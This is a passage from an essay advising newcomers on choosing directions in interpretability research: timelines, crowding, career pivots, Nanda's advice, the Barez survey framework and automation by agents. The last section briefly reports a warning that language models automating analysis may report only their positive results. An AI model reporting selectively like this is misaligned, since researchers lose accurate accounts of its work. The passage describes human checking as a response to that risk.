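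It could also keep entries private for a year, so that registering an idea wouldn't reveal it to competitors. Lee warns that a system for publishing failures "that no one uses solves nothing", so funders and mentorship programs could require a short entry at the start and end of each project.

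## Choosing a direction as a newcomer

Until there are better records of failed projects, newcomers have to choose a direction without knowing how much of it others have already tried. They also have little time, because a first project takes about a year from the first tutorial to a conference, and the leading groups in interpretability have typically changed direction after about 13 months.

### How long a first project takes

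In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each. He reports that people new to the field who join his group in the MATS mentorship program can often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months of full-time work. If the main project takes four months and writing it up takes one, a newcomer could post a preprint seven months after starting. Peer review and the wait for the conference might add another six months, for a total of 13.

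For the work to come out before a leading group leaves, the newcomer has to start early enough:

latest start = time until the group leaves − length of the project

The table applies this to the shortest, median and longest intervals found for earlier directions, and to the 17 months between *Towards Monosemanticity* and DeepMind's withdrawal from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). All figures are in months after the founding paper.

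| Leading group leaves after | Latest start for a preprint | Latest start for a conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | Too late from the beginning |
| 13 | 6 | 0 |
| 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 21 | 14 | 8 |

A student who took up SAEs at the start of July 2024, nine months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, would have finished her practice projects by the end of August, a few weeks after DeepMind released its free trained SAEs. She would have posted a preprint at the end of January 2025. In February, another group reported that SAE probes rarely beat ordinary ones, and in late March DeepMind scaled back its SAE research. If she had submitted her paper to a July conference, she would have presented it almost four months after DeepMind's change.

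How much this mattered would depend on the newcomer's question, even among SAE projects that take about the same time. If she had designed a new activation function for SAEs, she would have been competing with several similar designs for a small gain on a score that few people trusted. If she had compared SAEs with a well-tuned linear probe on a practical task, DeepMind's announcement would have made her paper more relevant.

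### What competition does to research

Hill and Stein (2025), two economists, measured what happens when several teams pursue the same result. Their paper, *Race to the Bottom*, uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of three-dimensional protein structures. Its records show when two teams were working on the same protein and include objective measures of how well each structure was determined. To estimate how promising a protein had looked, they predicted its citations from facts known beforehand, such as which organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it.

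Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. They argue that promising projects attract more teams, and each team publishes early for fear of coming second.

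Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the link between promise and low quality. To check this, the economists looked at federally funded groups whose job is to add a wide variety of structures to the archive. These groups publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race. The link was weaker among them, which suggests that competition causes at least part of it.

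In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked researchers to imagine a project with promising early results. Among 309 structural biologists, the expected time to finish it was 17 months for those told that a rival was very unlikely and 11 months for those told that a rival was very likely. The second group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index that covered steps such as repeating the main experiment and reviewing the code. The wider survey had 8,237 respondents in ten fields, none of them computer science, and the expected time was shorter in every field when a rival was likely.

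Projects that come second lose some recognition, but not most of it. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured this loss in structural biology. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's research magazine, reports that second-place projects were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21 percent fewer citations.

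Hill and Stein name three conditions for their results to apply in another field. Researchers must agree on which projects are promising, losing a race must carry a real penalty, and extra time must improve the work. Interpretability researchers probably agree less about which projects are promising than structural biologists do. Papers from Anthropic and lists of open problems direct many people to the same topics, but the field has no equivalent of a catalogue of unsolved proteins. Nobody seems to have measured the penalty for coming second in interpretability. Extra time probably does improve the work, since a rushed team can easily leave out a strong baseline or a second model.

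The damage from rushing may be easier to repair in interpretability than in structural biology. Improving a protein structure usually requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. In interpretability, a student can often rerun an experiment on a small model in a day if the original team released its code.

### Changing fields and taking risks

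Many newcomers to interpretability come from other fields. *The pivot penalty in research*, a 2025 *Nature* study of millions of papers and patents by Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues, found that the further scientists moved from their previous work, the less impact their new papers tended to have. The researchers measured that distance by comparing the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those the same scientist had cited before.

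In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper praised the data but thought the researchers had paid too little attention to the benefits of changing fields. The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer, and questioned the use of journals to measure distance.

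The study would count a switch from SAEs to attribution graphs as a very small move, because the researcher would mostly go on citing the same conferences and websites. A physicist taking up interpretability would count as a much larger move. The penalty is therefore better evidence about entering the field than about changing direction within it, and it doesn't apply to students who have no earlier work to move away from.

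Working on an unusual question also carries risk. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans used millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals researchers had studied together. They compared papers that introduced new chemicals or new links with papers that went deeper into known ones. The innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of never publishing anything.

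That risk may be smaller in interpretability, where a student whose idea fails can still write it up for a forum. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who release careful negative results, and he considers such results much better than poorly supported positive ones. A forum post may still count for little with a university hiring committee, so the advantage depends on the job the student wants.

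### Crowded or neglected

A crowded direction has practical advantages for a beginner. Someone has already written the software, trained the dictionaries and established which baselines a paper needs. It is also easier to find a mentor, and employers will recognize the work. But the easiest questions are answered first, and a beginner is unlikely to finish before an experienced team working on the same question.

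In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda applied this reasoning to interpretability as a whole. He expected it to be "disproportionately oversubscribed" compared with other kinds of AI safety research, partly because its puzzles are attractive and partly because it has better teaching materials. He said people with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected area. But he also said people in AI safety often pay too much attention to neglectedness and assume that researchers can switch areas more easily than they can. He thought he would be much less effective elsewhere because he is motivated by quick feedback from experiments.

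Nanda's career shows the attraction of a small field. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that interpretability was tiny when he joined, and that people who enter a fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members. He attributed his success mostly to luck and good timing. His example may understate the risk, because people who joined equally small fields that never grew aren't usually interviewed about it.

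A neglected direction may also be empty because several groups tried it and said nothing. Suppose a student thinks an idea has a 30 percent chance of being workable, and that a competent group would succeed with a workable idea half the time. If three groups have tried it and failed, the chance that it is workable falls to

(0.3 × 0.5³) / (0.3 × 0.5³ + 0.7) ≈ 0.05

A single failure would lower the estimate to about 18 percent, but a student who hears about none of these attempts still believes 30 percent. The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If three groups failed using the same poor tool, their failures are weaker evidence than if they had used different tools.

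Some neglected directions still have unanswered questions, as Cammarata found when he went back to circuits in image models. It is useful to find out why people left a direction and whether that reason still applies.

### Nanda's advice to newcomers

Nanda warns that interpretability often has fads, which are very popular for a year or so until researchers find their limitations and move on. Newcomers who learn the field from older papers may not realize that researchers have moved on. In 2025 he said that some people were still interpreting small models trained on algorithmic tasks, an approach that had been popular three years earlier but that he no longer considered very productive. In his guide he calls incremental SAE research a fad that was ending, and includes some of his own papers in the criticism.

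He still recommends SAEs to newcomers as tools, especially for investigating something mysterious, and supports work on substantially different ways of learning dictionaries. He objects to projects whose only motivation is to see what happens when someone uses an SAE. He also recommended attribution graphs, and thought researchers were neglecting models that reason at length before answering.

Nanda says novelty doesn't matter for practice projects. He suggests easy ways to choose a question, such as making a small extension to a published paper or asking a mentor for an idea. Later on, he recommends working in sprints of one or two weeks and switching projects after each one unless the work looks really promising.

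One reader asked Nanda whether to spend hours, days or weeks choosing a research area before learning the basics. He replied that a weekend project would probably teach people more about whether interpretability suits them than a lot of reading and thinking would. He said people often get so absorbed in finding the best thing to do that they never do anything. Another newcomer admitted to this habit, following link after link and changing plans with each new article.

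Nanda leads a team at DeepMind and takes on about eight MATS participants every six months, and his guide invites readers to apply. He needs people who can run experiments quickly and compare the results with strong baselines, and he tells newcomers to practice these skills. His advice can still be right, and he sometimes argues against his own interests, as when he says interpretability attracts too many people. But a student who wants to study the theory of neural networks at a university may need different skills and a longer project.

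His specific recommendations also go out of date. He stopped recommending his 2022 list of open problems after about 19 months. In September 2025 he wrote that attribution graphs hadn't yet "played out", and by the end of 2026 they had become a routine tool. His advice about short projects should last longer than the topics he recommends.

### The survey's decision framework

Barez and colleagues start from the researcher's goal. They divide interpretability into six orientations, each broader than a research direction because it can include many questions and methods. The table lists the goal they match with each orientation and their ratings of how soon the work might have an impact and how well it scales to large models.

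| Main goal | Suggested orientation | Time to impact | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make current systems safer now | Pragmatic | Short | High |
| Guarantee the absence of harmful behavior | Ambitious | Long | Low |
| Explain how abilities develop during training | Developmental | Long | Low |
| Predict and prevent bad behavior while training a model | Across time | Medium | Medium |
| Let ordinary users ask a model to explain itself | Introspective | Medium | High |
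| Analyze more than people could by hand | Automated | Short | Medium |

The framework presents the orientations as compatible, so a student could, for example, use a simple probe during training to give early warning of bad behavior. It is also useful for noticing when a project doesn't fit a goal. Someone who wants to make current systems safer would have trouble justifying a year on a two-layer toy network.

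The framework doesn't account for crowding. It would direct a student who wanted guarantees about future models to ambitious interpretability whether ten groups were working on it or two of the largest had just left. The survey does mention that both orientations concerned with training need saved copies of a model from different stages of training, which are hard to get. A newcomer would do well to check whether they can get these copies before choosing either orientation.

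The people who wrote the survey have interests too. Some work at Anthropic or at Martian, an AI company, and some helped develop the orientations they describe. Stella Biderman's work, for instance, is one of the main sources for interpretability across time. That may be why the survey presents all six orientations as reasonable choices and calls the division of resources between them an open problem, but someone with only one year to spend needs a more definite answer.

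### Skills that outlast a direction

Nanda lists four techniques that every newcomer should be able to code: activation patching, linear probes, using an SAE, and finding the texts that most strongly activate part of a model. Probes and patching have outlasted several research directions. Of the four, only SAEs come from a direction that later became crowded, and Nanda says newcomers need to know how to use one but not train one.

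Experience with baselines also transfers. A student who learned in 2024 to tune a linear probe for comparison with an SAE could have used the same skill in 2026 to monitor a model for harmful requests. Detailed knowledge of how particular models behave transfers too, although it needs updating as new models come out.

Some knowledge loses its value sooner than the rest. Few people will need to know the quirks of one set of Gemma 2 dictionaries once researchers stop using Gemma 2. When two projects look equally interesting, a beginner can reasonably choose the one that would teach more even if the direction ended next month.

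### Checks that take a week

A student can learn a lot about a direction in five working days.

1. Read five recent papers and note whether each compares its method with something simple, such as prompting or a linear probe. If none does, the direction's main claim may be untested, and running that comparison could be a good first project.
2. Find the people who wrote the founding papers and built the main tools, and look at what they have published in the past six months. Lab updates and forum posts are more current than conference papers.
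3. Write to a few authors and ask what they tried that didn't work. Students and other first authors may have more time to reply than team leaders.
4. Write one sentence about what the project would add to the most similar existing paper. Nanda points out that language models now make literature searches easy, so there is little excuse for repeating published work by accident.
5. Spend the last day or two reproducing one small result, along with the simplest alternative. This also tests whether the student enjoys the work.

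These checks would have given mixed results for SAEs in July 2024. The first would have raised doubts, because most papers reported reconstruction scores and few compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks. The second would have been reassuring, because Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were all working on SAEs. The third might have confirmed the doubts, since DeepMind's team had published several disappointing results that year. Founders usually leave a direction after its problems have appeared, so a newcomer can learn more about its health from their leaving than from their staying.

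If the founders of a direction have left but its method compares well with baselines, the method may have become a standard tool that a student can use to study something else. If the founders are still working on the direction but nobody has compared its method with baselines, the student should do that before trying to improve the method.

### When agents run the easy experiments

AI agents may use up easy ideas faster than people did. If a new method has 60 obvious variations and ten groups each test a different one every two months, they will finish in a year. If agents let each group test one a week, the groups will finish in six weeks, before a newcomer following Nanda's schedule has completed the practice projects.

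Interpretability is especially exposed to the effects of coding assistants because much of the research consists of small prototypes and needs relatively little computing power. In a mid-2025 interview with Wiblin, Nanda said these assistants were better at producing prototypes than at working in the large, complex codebases used to train leading models. He also thought language models helped newcomers more than experts. His latest MATS group had been notably more productive than earlier ones, and he guessed that better models were the reason. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

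By 2026 researchers were automating more of the process. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes systems that find a circuit's parts and also explain what the circuit does. *Mechanist* and the agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues are other examples. This automation makes faster crowding plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it. There is no evidence, for instance, that agents were responsible for the quick improvements to the J-lens.

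Evidence from other sciences suggests that AI may also concentrate researchers in the same areas. *Risky Business*, an article from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), describes a study published in *Nature* in January 2026 by James Evans, one of the three researchers behind the 2015 work on risk, and his colleagues. They used a language model to identify which of 41 million papers were produced with the help of AI. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many articles as those who didn't, and the AI tools favored established fields over new ideas. The threefold difference doesn't show how much AI speeds anyone up, because productive researchers may be more likely to adopt it. If the second finding also holds in interpretability, agents will work first on directions that are already crowded.

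Automating the analysis creates other work for people. Barez and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat the same mistake across every feature it analyzes, and that language models may report only their positive results. In the workflow they recommend, people choose what to study, check a sample of the explanations, investigate failures and interpret the findings. They suggest that experts review, say, 5 percent of explanations without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. A newcomer could learn a lot from this checking, though someone who has never done the analysis by hand may struggle to spot a bad explanation.

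Easy problems that an agent could solve in an hour are still useful for practice, but they are a poor basis for a first paper. Before committing to a project, a student can give an agent the one-sentence description from the fourth check and let it work for a day. If the agent produces most of the result, other groups can do so just as quickly, and the student should look for the part the agent couldn't do.
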